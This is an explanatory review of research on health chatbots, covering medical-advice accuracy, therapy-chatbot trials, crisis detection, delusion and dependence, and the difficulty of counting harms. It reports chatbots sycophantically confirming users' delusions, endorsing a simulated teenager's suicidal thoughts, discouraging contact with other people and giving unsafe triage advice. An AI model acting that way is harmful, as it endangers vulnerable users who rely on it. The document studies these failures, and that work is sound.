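An audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026 tested five chatbots on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate medical information half of the time* reports that the auditors rated 30% of answers "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic". All five topics attract misinformation, so the rate for everyday questions is probably lower. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) partly attributes the problem to the chatbots' sources, which include forums and social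 media but only the 30% to 50% of published studies that are freely available.

### What the user understands and does

Users can receive a correct suggestion from a chatbot and still leave it out of their own conclusions. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained one, so participants left out roughly half of the correct suggestions.

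The models offered 2.2 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those were right. Participants then listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Some judged the suggestions by the AI's tone, and one said it had seemed "pretty confident". Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

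Companies cannot reliably find these failures by having one model play the patient for another. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients chose the right service 57% of the time, much more often than the human participants did, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get wrong.

Researchers know least about the last stage, what people do with the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on chatbot advice whatever its quality. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, describes experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. According to the review, this evidence is mostly about intentions, since few researchers have observed whether people went on to seek care.

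The best figures on forgone care come from surveys, such as KFF's poll and the British finding, cited by Rowe, that one in five users decided against professional care after a chatbot's advice. Rowe also reports that one in seven people in the UK use a chatbot instead of seeing a GP. These figures do not separate people who needed care from people with colds and sore muscles, who may have avoided an unnecessary appointment by using the chatbot.

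### What people would otherwise have done

An error rate alone cannot show whether a chatbot helps or harms, because that also depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 100 people have an emergency, and all follow a chatbot that misses 8% of emergencies, as ChatGPT-5.5 did on the lung questions. Ninety-two go to hospital. That is seven fewer than without the chatbot if 99 would have gone anyway, but 22 more if only 70 would have gone.

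The real result is less favourable to chatbots, because people inclined to stay at home may also describe their symptoms as mild. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested something similar by adding a relative's or friend's reassurance to the message. In borderline cases this changed the recommended level of care in 13% of answers, compared with 3% otherwise. Nearly all the changed answers were still clinically acceptable, so the effect is modest.

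For most people, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a doctor or both. People using the 2024 models were no better at choosing the right service than people using a web search, and they were worse at naming the illness. This comparison is becoming outdated because the models have improved and search engines now put AI summaries at the top of their results.

*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* tested the symptom checkers Ada and WebMD and two versions of ChatGPT on the histories of 37 emergency department patients. Ada gave unsafe advice for 14% of patients, WebMD for 19%, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 for 41% and ChatGPT with GPT-4 for 22%. Ada, WebMD and GPT-4 differed by three patients at most, and both ChatGPT models are long out of date.

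Rowe's figure of 10% to 15% for diagnostic error in primary care is hard to compare with the chatbot figures, even though some of them are similar, because it counts wrong diagnoses and the chatbot tests mostly count wrong levels of urgency. A doctor can also examine the patient and arrange to see her again.

Chatbots are most likely to help people who have no other source of advice, but evidence about this group is the most limited. Rowe cites a report by Anthropic in which some users told Claude they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional. DeVerna and colleagues argue that a chatbot may be the only affordable medical advice for people with language barriers or no access to care, but add that answers are less accurate in other languages than in English. The four-country study supports both concern about chatbots and their use, because a missing referral does the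 most harm where clinicians are scarce, and a correct answer is also most valuable there. The researchers had no data on what their users would have done without ChatGPT.

For people who already have a doctor, the likely benefits are more modest and better understood. The family physician Kenny Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, lists low-stakes tasks that chatbots can help with, such as translating jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. A doctor can still correct a mistake in each of these tasks.

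A trial could answer much of this by recruiting people with new symptoms, giving half of them a current chatbot, and recording what care everyone sought and how they fared. No such trial of a model released in 2026 appears to have been published. In the 2026 studies, researchers typed in prepared cases. In the only large experiment with ordinary people, participants used models from 2024 and only imagined being ill.

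## Chatbots used as therapists: benefit, missed crises and delusion

Chatbot therapy has stronger evidence than chatbot advice on physical illness, because researchers have run randomised trials in which people with real symptoms talked to a chatbot for weeks. Symptoms mostly eased in those trials, but the trials excluded many of the people a chatbot could hurt most, so the evidence on harm comes from simulated conversations, surveys, and reports by users and their families.

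### Relief over weeks, and one study over a year

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapy conversations curated by experts. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts to use the app for four weeks, then kept access for another four weeks without prompts.

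According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores on the 0-to-27 PHQ-9 scale fell by 7.9 points over eight weeks among Therabot users and by 4.2 points in the waiting group. A five-point fall is a meaningful improvement for an individual. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, but the waiting group improved by more than half as much. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more among Therabot users.

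Jacobson compared the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy, but the trial had no therapy group to test that comparison. Participants also knew whether they had the chatbot, and people on a waiting list may put off seeking other help, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

In 2026 Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues reported a larger trial that did include human therapy, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. They assigned 995 Israeli university students in psychological distress to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, students using Kai scored about 2.2 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than students in either of the other groups. The group therapy apparently did no more for anxiety than waiting did, so Kai's advantage over it is weak evidence that the chatbot can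 match good therapy. Kai did no better than either alternative for symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), a smaller trial, compared ordinary ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app built for therapy, and with no chatbot in 147 people who were not in psychiatric treatment. After three weeks, both chatbots had lowered scores on one of two depression questionnaires, but neither had clearly changed anxiety or wellbeing. ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT, although the trial was too small to detect a modest difference.

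The longest study, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used the therapy app Ash, for up to 12 months. It had no comparison group, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. By ten weeks the average depression score had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), and the improvement lasted to 12 months. But only 35% of participants used Ash at all in the second half of the year. The benefit may have continued after people stopped using the app, or many may have recovered without it, since depression often lifts by itself.

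The average also does not show that the researchers classed 57% of Ash's users as non-responders. At six weeks, only 5 of 217 users had deteriorated on the depression scale. This is weak evidence against the prediction that harm from chatbot therapy grows over months, because the study had no comparable group that went without Ash and the researchers excluded anyone who never completed a follow-up questionnaire.

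Older trials give less reason to expect lasting benefit. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an analysis that pooled 18 trials with 3,477 participants. Chatbots reduced depression by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with the largest effect at around eight weeks and no substantial effect detected at three months. However, only two of the trials followed people for that long, according to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, and those two could easily have missed a small lasting benefit.

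| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Effect on depression | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms | Waiting list | 3.7 points better at 8 weeks (27-point scale) | Staff read every reply after it went out |
| Kai | 995 distressed students | Group therapy; waiting list | 2.0 points better than the waiting list at 12 weeks (same scale) | Support team available day and night |
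| ChatMind | 44 adults | No chatbot (43 adults) | 0.47 standard deviations better at 3 weeks | Automatic crisis detection only |
| ChatGPT | 60 adults | No chatbot (the same 43) | 0.44 standard deviations better at 3 weeks | ChatGPT's own safeguards only |
| Ash | 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms | Nobody | 0.93 standard deviations better than at the start, at 10 weeks | Clinicians reviewed sessions that software flagged |

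### Why a monitored trial says little about ChatGPT

Therabot's safety record reflects both the chatbot's behavior and human supervision. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* that the Dartmouth team screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to detect users in crisis, and had clinicians review every message Therabot sent. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

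That makes 28 interventions in four weeks or slightly longer, among 106 people who had passed the screening. Without the interventions, most of these incidents might have come to nothing, or one might have ended in a death. Someone who types the same message into ChatGPT has not been screened, and no clinician will phone her the next day. After the trial, Heinz said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health", according to Dartmouth.

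According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai had similar backing from a human support team, which the system alerts when it detects acute distress. Hull and colleagues excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts from the Ash study. Clinicians checked a random 1,200 of the study's 7,493 sessions for crises that the software had missed and found none. The software caught crises in 76 sessions, but by the usual statistics it could still have missed as many as about 17 in the sessions that nobody checked.

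The trial by Kuta and colleagues is better evidence on general-purpose chatbots because nobody supervised the conversations. Participants reported no adverse events, but the ChatGPT group had 60 people, so the trial could have missed a harm that affected one user in 20. The harms at issue here are probably much rarer than that.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Moore and colleagues read ten professional guidelines and identified 17 features of good therapy. Among other things, a therapist should not enable suicidal thinking, go along with delusions or encourage mania. They then tested how models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, replied to clients with these problems. Even larger and newer models gave inappropriate replies. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before.

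Researchers have since tested newer models, often in longer conversations, partly because the deaths behind the Garcia and Raine lawsuits followed months of chatbot use. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations, written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, that covered 23 kinds of crisis. The most common failure came after a model had recognised the crisis. In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognition, it still left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming the right crisis service.

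Models also scored lower on conversations with several turns (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%). The researchers do not explain the gap, because the clinicians who labelled each turn disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how risk builds up within a conversation. An AI model played 30 kinds of user, each with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to nine chatbots for up to ten turns while another model rated the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

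Replies were rated more concerning as conversations went on, and the ratings rose fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Simulated users who pursued the same six aims but had no vulnerability drew much less concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating, 1.0, followed by GPT-5 at 3.0, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models did better than older ones except in the Grok family. Because Claude models had also played the users and done the rating, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest.

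These results have two limitations. The simulated users were told to draw out failures, so the ratings reflect how chatbots behave under pressure rather than in typical chats. Clinicians who rated the same exchanges agreed with one another only modestly, about as well as they agreed with the AI judge, so even experts differ on what counts as a concerning reply.

Individual examples show how much the failures can vary. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an AI model played a teenage girl who hinted at suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 asked directly about her safety after her first message. Eleven turns into another conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro reassured her that she was not being dramatic and suggested distractions, but did not mention her safety or a crisis line. At turn 20, Grok 4.3 gave her two crisis lines and endorsed her suicidal thoughts in the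 same reply.

A decline over long conversations may be avoidable. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) presents a layered system for detecting suicide risk and reports that it worked as well in conversations of 11 to 18 turns as in shorter ones. It is still hard to set a standard for when a system should detect risk. Even when at least two of the study's annotators agreed that a conversation became risky, they picked the same turn as the starting point only 61% of the time.

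The most pessimistic figure comes from *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), which turned 18 documented cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios and ran them on four models. Another model judged that 37% of the replies made harm more likely and 53% made it less likely. The 37% figure is a poor estimate of how often real chatbots do harm, because the researchers scripted the users' messages in advance, so each simulated person grew sicker whatever the chatbot replied. The judge also saw each reply without the preceding conversation.

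Even the longest of these tests are short. *DistressBench* includes 20 conversations of about 40 turns, while people who report serious harm have often used a chatbot for a year.

### Agreement that confirms false beliefs

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, can strengthen a delusion through replies that look kind or merely enthusiastic. Suppose a man who has been sleeping badly thinks he has found a hidden pattern in physics:

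1. He describes the idea, and the chatbot praises it and adds supporting detail.
2. He takes the detail as independent confirmation, although the chatbot built it from his own words.
3. He returns with a bolder version. The earlier messages are now part of what the chatbot works from, so it treats the idea as settled.
4. Friends who doubt him seem less well informed than the chatbot, and he talks to them less.

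Weilnhammer and colleagues call this kind of pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Any one reply might be harmless, and the same encouragement could help a user with low confidence.

The largest set of real cases comes from King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, September 2026) covers 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements.

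The raters found clear signs of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, or 55%. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the belief. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones (57% versus 34%). Morrin and colleagues suggest this may reflect sycophancy, since flattery reinforces a sense of greatness more readily than a sense of threat. ChatGPT featured in 68% of all reports, probably in part because it has the most users. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide.

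The series cannot show how common such harm is. People found the form because they already blamed a chatbot, nobody checked the accounts against medical records or chat logs, and the raters agreed only moderately on which reports described a delusion. The group's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and two of the King's researchers receive funding from OpenAI for other work.

The form's questions probably shaped some results. Belief that the AI was conscious was the most common delusional theme, at 46%, but the version for relatives asked directly whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive. That version did not ask about past diagnoses. Raters recorded earlier mental illness in 32% of all reports, including 55% of those from people writing about themselves and 9% of those from people writing about someone else. The 55% figure is probably closer to the truth.

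### Dependence and withdrawal from other people

Controlled evidence is weakest on dependence. None of the randomised trials of Therabot, Kai or ChatMind measured it as a main outcome. Morrin and colleagues cite research in the journal Science that links sycophantic AI to greater dependence and less considerate behaviour towards others, but that finding concerns chatbots that flatter and does not show the effects of months of therapy-like use.

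In the Ash study, loneliness fell and social contact rose over ten weeks, the opposite of what one would expect if the app were replacing people. But the study had no comparison group, and because depression makes people withdraw, these changes could be part of recovering from it. Ash also encouraged some users to lean on friends and family, more often when their depression was worse, and a general-purpose chatbot may not do this.

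Evidence on the other side comes from people describing a problem they already have. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The most common kind of complaint was difficulty controlling one's own use, as would be expected on such forums. In the King's series, 57% of reports mentioned social isolation, but the share differed by 54 percentage points between users' own accounts and other people's, and the relatives' form asked about isolation directly.

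The best available figures come from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. Only 22% scored at or above the midpoint of a scale measuring reliance on the chatbot. Reliance was higher among people whose chatbot acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or urged them to keep talking, even after the researchers adjusted for distress, suicidal thoughts and frequency of use. These links were moderate at most, and reliance could be the cause rather than the effect, since someone who relies on a chatbot may ask it to act as a therapist.

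### Why people with suicidal thoughts turn to chatbots

The same survey, published in November 2026, is the most direct evidence on this question because about half of the participants had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Varadarajan and colleagues based the survey questions on Reddit posts in which people explained their use.

The most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53%). Far fewer participants cited cost (31%) or delays in getting professional help (29%). A lack of care cannot explain this, since 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. A lack of friends alone cannot explain it either, since only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. One in five feared what might happen after telling a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look after a husband with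 Alzheimer's during a hospital stay.

Such motives are hard for clinics to address, because a shorter waiting list does not help a patient who fears being a burden. Psychologists think this fear may contribute to suicidal thinking, and a chatbot that lets patients avoid facing it may bring relief but leave the fear in place. Varadarajan and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis, which their survey could not test.

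Three-quarters of participants found the conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. People with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported greater reliance on the chatbot and more harmful behaviour by it. Harmful behaviour meant encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people, or reinforcing a belief with no basis in reality.

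| Participants | Share reporting at least one of the three behaviours |
|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 54% |
| No active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 44% |
| Active suicidal thoughts in the past year | 67% |
| Psychiatric hospital stay in the past year (21 people) | 90% |

Heavier use does not explain the pattern, because people who used chatbots more often did not report more of this behaviour. The answers come from memory, and a person in despair may remember or interpret a reply differently. But Weilnhammer and colleagues found something similar when they tested chatbots on simulated users with and without a vulnerability, so the replies probably explain part of the difference.

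Nearly nine in ten survey participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and almost all of them approved, but they were no more likely to contact a professional afterwards. People whose chatbot suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, though the suggestion may not have caused the contact. Participants with suicidal thoughts were less keen than others on crisis resources or an immediate handover to a human, and those with several signs of high risk were the least keen.

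The sample is skewed towards satisfied users because it includes only people who had used a chatbot for support in the past year and were well enough to complete a paid online survey. It probably under-represents people who gave up after a bad experience, and it excludes anyone who died.

### Whether chatbots cause illness, worsen it or attract people who are already ill

Lonely and distressed people certainly seek out chatbots, and companionship was the most common reason for use in the King's series. Illness can also increase use. Someone becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, so a sudden burst of late-night chatting may be an early symptom. Coincidence would produce many cases too. If one adult in 4,000 develops a psychotic illness each year, which is a plausible rate, then 225,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would fall ill in a year even if the chatbot had no effect.

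In the King's reports, raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45% of cases and the worsening of an existing one in 11%. These figures are weak evidence that chatbots cause illness. The raters agreed poorly on which cases were new, and relatives' reports often lacked any psychiatric history, so an old illness could easily look new. Some people are also at high risk of psychosis for years without a diagnosis.

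The case that chatbots worsen illness is stronger, because more than one kind of evidence supports it. Chatbots respond worse to simulated users with psychosis or mania than to healthy ones, users with more severe problems report more harmful replies, and doctors have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite cases in which people with well-managed schizophrenia relapsed after a chatbot told them their diagnosis was wrong. Good doctors tell families not to confirm a relative's delusions, so constant confirmation from a chatbot probably does harm. Still, no study has followed similar patients with and without a chatbot, so the size of the effect is unknown.

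Model updates can help distinguish between these explanations. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and in the same month it expanded ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. If hospital admissions for psychosis had then risen among ChatGPT's users but not among users of other chatbots, attraction would be a poor explanation, because an update does not change overnight who is ill. In the King's series, most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. But only 86 reports gave a date, chatbot use was growing fast, and the reporting form opened that August, which made harms from around that time more likely to be reported.

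## Why the harm is hard to count

Nobody knows how many people chatbots have injured or helped. Regulators can make rough estimates for drugs because an established system passes reports of harm from patients to the regulator, but most of that system does not exist for chatbots.

### How a drug injury reaches the FDA

Suppose a woman starts a new blood pressure drug and her liver fails two months later.

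1. Her medical record lists the drug, the dose and the start date, so her doctor can see that the illness followed the prescription.
2. The doctor, a pharmacist or the woman herself reports it to the maker or the FDA. American doctors have no duty to report, but a maker that learns of a serious reaction missing from the drug's label must tell the FDA within 15 days.
3. The report names a specific product, so the FDA can group it with other reports about the same drug.
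4. Analysts check whether liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports for that drug. If it does, they can search insurance claims and health records, and compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

Device makers have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, and hospitals must also report deaths that a device may have caused. Doctors and patients never report most side effects. Insurance claims and health records make up for some of this by showing how many people took a drug, including those who were fine. That total is the denominator needed to turn a count of reports into a rate.

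### Where the chain breaks for a chatbot

Medical records have no standard place for chatbots. Doctors don't prescribe them and no product code identifies them, so a conversation enters the record only if the patient mentions it and somebody types it in. Often the patient won't have connected the harm to the chatbot. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a user who never links her late diagnosis to a chatbot's false reassurance.

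In the US, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot does not have to report injuries to the FDA, just as no law required Metabolife to pass on the complaints it received about ephedra. The EU's AI Act does require makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, but a company can report only the deaths it hears about. Starting in July 2027, a 2025 California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they referred users to crisis services, which does not show how many users were injured.

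People's conversations with AI are private. DeVerna and colleagues point out that AI companies give researchers no automated access to them, and that when someone runs an open model on their own computer, even its maker cannot see what it told them. They go a little too far in writing that no record exists outside the platform. ChatGPT users in the four-country study were able to hand over their complete histories, although someone has to think to ask for them.

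The product also keeps changing, so a report that names "ChatGPT" could refer to any of several models. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a user in distress may get her answer from a model she did not choose.

### Suicide among a billion users

Even a perfect list of cases would not reveal a small effect on a common harm. If one billion people used chatbots and their suicide rate was 9 per 100,000 a year, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect.

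Newer figures raise the total. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese-language item relaying Bloomberg. The latest global suicide rate, for 2021, is 8.9 per 100,000, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At that rate, about 107,000 of those users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 300 a day.

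If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate by 1%, about 1,070 more or fewer people would die each year. Case reports could not show which was happening, because either way families and journalists would find a great many people who had used ChatGPT shortly before they died. A transcript can show that a chatbot treated one person terribly, but not how many others would have died anyway. Case reports also miss people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, because there is no death certificate or lawsuit to record them.

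According to Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar estimate. He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that about 10% of those people used ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500. A psychologist quoted in the article objects that no data connects those deaths to ChatGPT. The figure is a reasonable rough guess at how many users would die by suicide anyway, but she is right that it doesn't count deaths caused by ChatGPT.

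A 1% change in suicides among ChatGPT's users would be hard to detect mainly because researchers don't know exactly what total to expect. If they did, a change of 1,070 in a yearly total of 107,000 would stand out, since random variation would typically move that total by only about 330. *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (Global Issues, 2025) gives regional rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. Applied to 1.2 billion people, those rates give 48,000 and 138,000 deaths. ChatGPT's users come from many regions, so the true figure lies somewhere in between, but nobody can place it to within 1%.

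The example leaves out a good deal:

- Users are not an average population. They are probably younger, and some of them turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair.
- The death counts are poor. Our World in Data's *Reported suicide rates* warns that many countries under-report suicide, and WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) notes that most deaths worldwide are not registered with a usable cause.
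- A person who asks for recipes counts the same as one who talks about dying every night.
- A net effect of zero could hide 2,000 deaths caused and 2,000 prevented.

### What OpenAI has counted

OpenAI published its estimates of the share of users in crisis on 27 October 2025 and does not appear to have updated them since. The last column below applies them to today's 1.2 billion weekly users, which assumes that the shares have not changed.

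| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The first two shares came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

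The numerator is the number of users whose messages OpenAI's detection system flagged. OpenAI warns that the system raises some false alarms, that one person can appear in more than one category, and that later measurements may not be comparable. When a condition is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can greatly inflate the count. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a share of 0.05%, most of the figure for psychosis and mania.

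OpenAI's estimate has a denominator, its weekly users, but no comparison group. Nobody knows what share of similar people who don't use ChatGPT would show the same signs in a week, so the estimate is not evidence for or against the claim that ChatGPT makes people ill. It does indicate how many people in crisis a bad reply could reach.

The company also reported that an update had cut undesirable replies in conversations about suicide by an estimated 65%. It did not publish the rate before or after the update, so outsiders cannot work out how many people in crisis still received a bad reply.

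### Health records

The largest search of health records, in Denmark, covered 10.7 million notes on 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. Researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of them, and found matches in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers judged that chatbot use was compatible with harm in 38 of these patients, most often by reinforcing delusions (11 patients). The notes of 32 patients described apparently constructive use, such as for company or help in understanding symptoms.

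Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, but this is not the risk of harm, because staff did not systematically ask patients about chatbots and the number who used one is unknown. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys of the general population or of chatbot users in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used these tools for their mental health. If only one in twenty of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, about 95% of the users would have been missing from the notes.

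In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. He may well be right that the notes miss many harmed patients, but they probably miss even more patients who used a chatbot without trouble, because staff have less reason to write that down. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

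*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to April 2026. The search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Raters classed 28 as having "AI psychosis", a media label and not a diagnosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

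Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a higher share than in the other groups. People at the start of an illness may be more vulnerable, but they may also be younger and use chatbots more, or doctors may take a fuller history from new patients. Most of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period covers more than half of the study, and chatbot use was growing throughout. Without knowing how many of Vanderbilt's patients with psychosis used a chatbot and never mentioned it, we can't calculate how common AI psychosis is among those who used one.

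News reports are a worse guide than either search. The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette, in *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), that what doctors see in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from the popular account.

### Poison centres and incident databases

American poison centres pool their calls in the National Poison Data System, which RAND (2026) describes as near-real-time surveillance. The system works well for substances. America's Poison Centers' *News Alerts* (2026) reports that teenage cases involving the allergy drug diphenhydramine rose from 10,068 in 2024 to 13,284 in 2025, while teenage cases of all kinds rose by 5.1%. These counts include only exposures that someone reported.

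The system sorts cases by what a person took, not by who suggested it, so the man who swapped his salt for sodium bromide would count as a bromide case. No count of poisonings prompted by AI seems to exist. Even if centres began to ask about AI use, they would not know how many people had asked a chatbot similar questions and come to no harm. Calls could also rise because chatbots give good advice. Rutgers Health describes a pregnant woman who took the wrong medicine and was told by an AI platform to contact poison control.

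Incident databases count incidents, and a single entry can cover many people. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers reports of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), covers all 38 patients in the Danish study. Another, *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), combines several lawsuits and deaths. Adding up the entries therefore does not give the number of people affected, and the monitor has no figure for how many people use the chatbots. It also classes the Danish findings as harm that chatbot use "directly led to", although the Danish researchers stress that they did not show cause and effect.

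The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed have the same gap, since nobody knows how many people could have filled in the form.

### Studies that could measure the effect

The most convincing design would be a randomised trial. A company could release a safer version of its chatbot to a random half of its users and, with their consent, link their accounts to health and death records. No one would lose access to anything, and companies already test new features on some users first. But the trial would have to be very large. The table shows the size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in suicide rates, assuming the global suicide rate as the baseline and the usual threshold for statistical significance.

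| Difference in suicide rate | Deaths needed | People followed for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 317,000 | 3.6 billion |
| 10% | 3,500 | 39 million |
| 25% | 630 | 7 million |

A 1% effect is too small to detect in practice, since the study would need three times as many people as ChatGPT has weekly users. A large company that cooperates could detect a 10% effect. Counting suicide attempts would help, because WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* indicates that there may be more than 20 for each adult suicide. With 20 times as many events, about 2 million people would be enough to detect a 10% difference. Recruiting people at high risk would further reduce the number needed.

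Researchers can sometimes detect an effect on suicide without following individuals. After the US launched its 988 crisis line in July 2022, a team used earlier trends to project 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34. The actual number was 35,529, or 11% fewer, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). Deaths fell by 18.2% in the states where answered calls rose most and by 10.6% in the states with low uptake. This difference is evidence that the line saved lives, but the large fall in low-uptake states suggests that something else also contributed. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* gives the same caution.

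The method would work for chatbots if companies published weekly usage figures by state and by model. Outages, model updates and state bans would provide the sudden changes it needs. It would still miss small effects, because suicide rates also change for other reasons.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies similar logic to individuals, comparing their social media posts from the year before and the year after they started using an AI companion, alongside three control groups. This method doesn't require companies' cooperation, but posts are a weak substitute for diagnoses, and people may start using a companion because their lives are already getting worse.

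Chat messages are timestamped, so a patient's chat log can show whether a delusion appeared before the chatbot began agreeing with it. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are studying such logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. To estimate risk, they would also need logs from similar people who stayed well.

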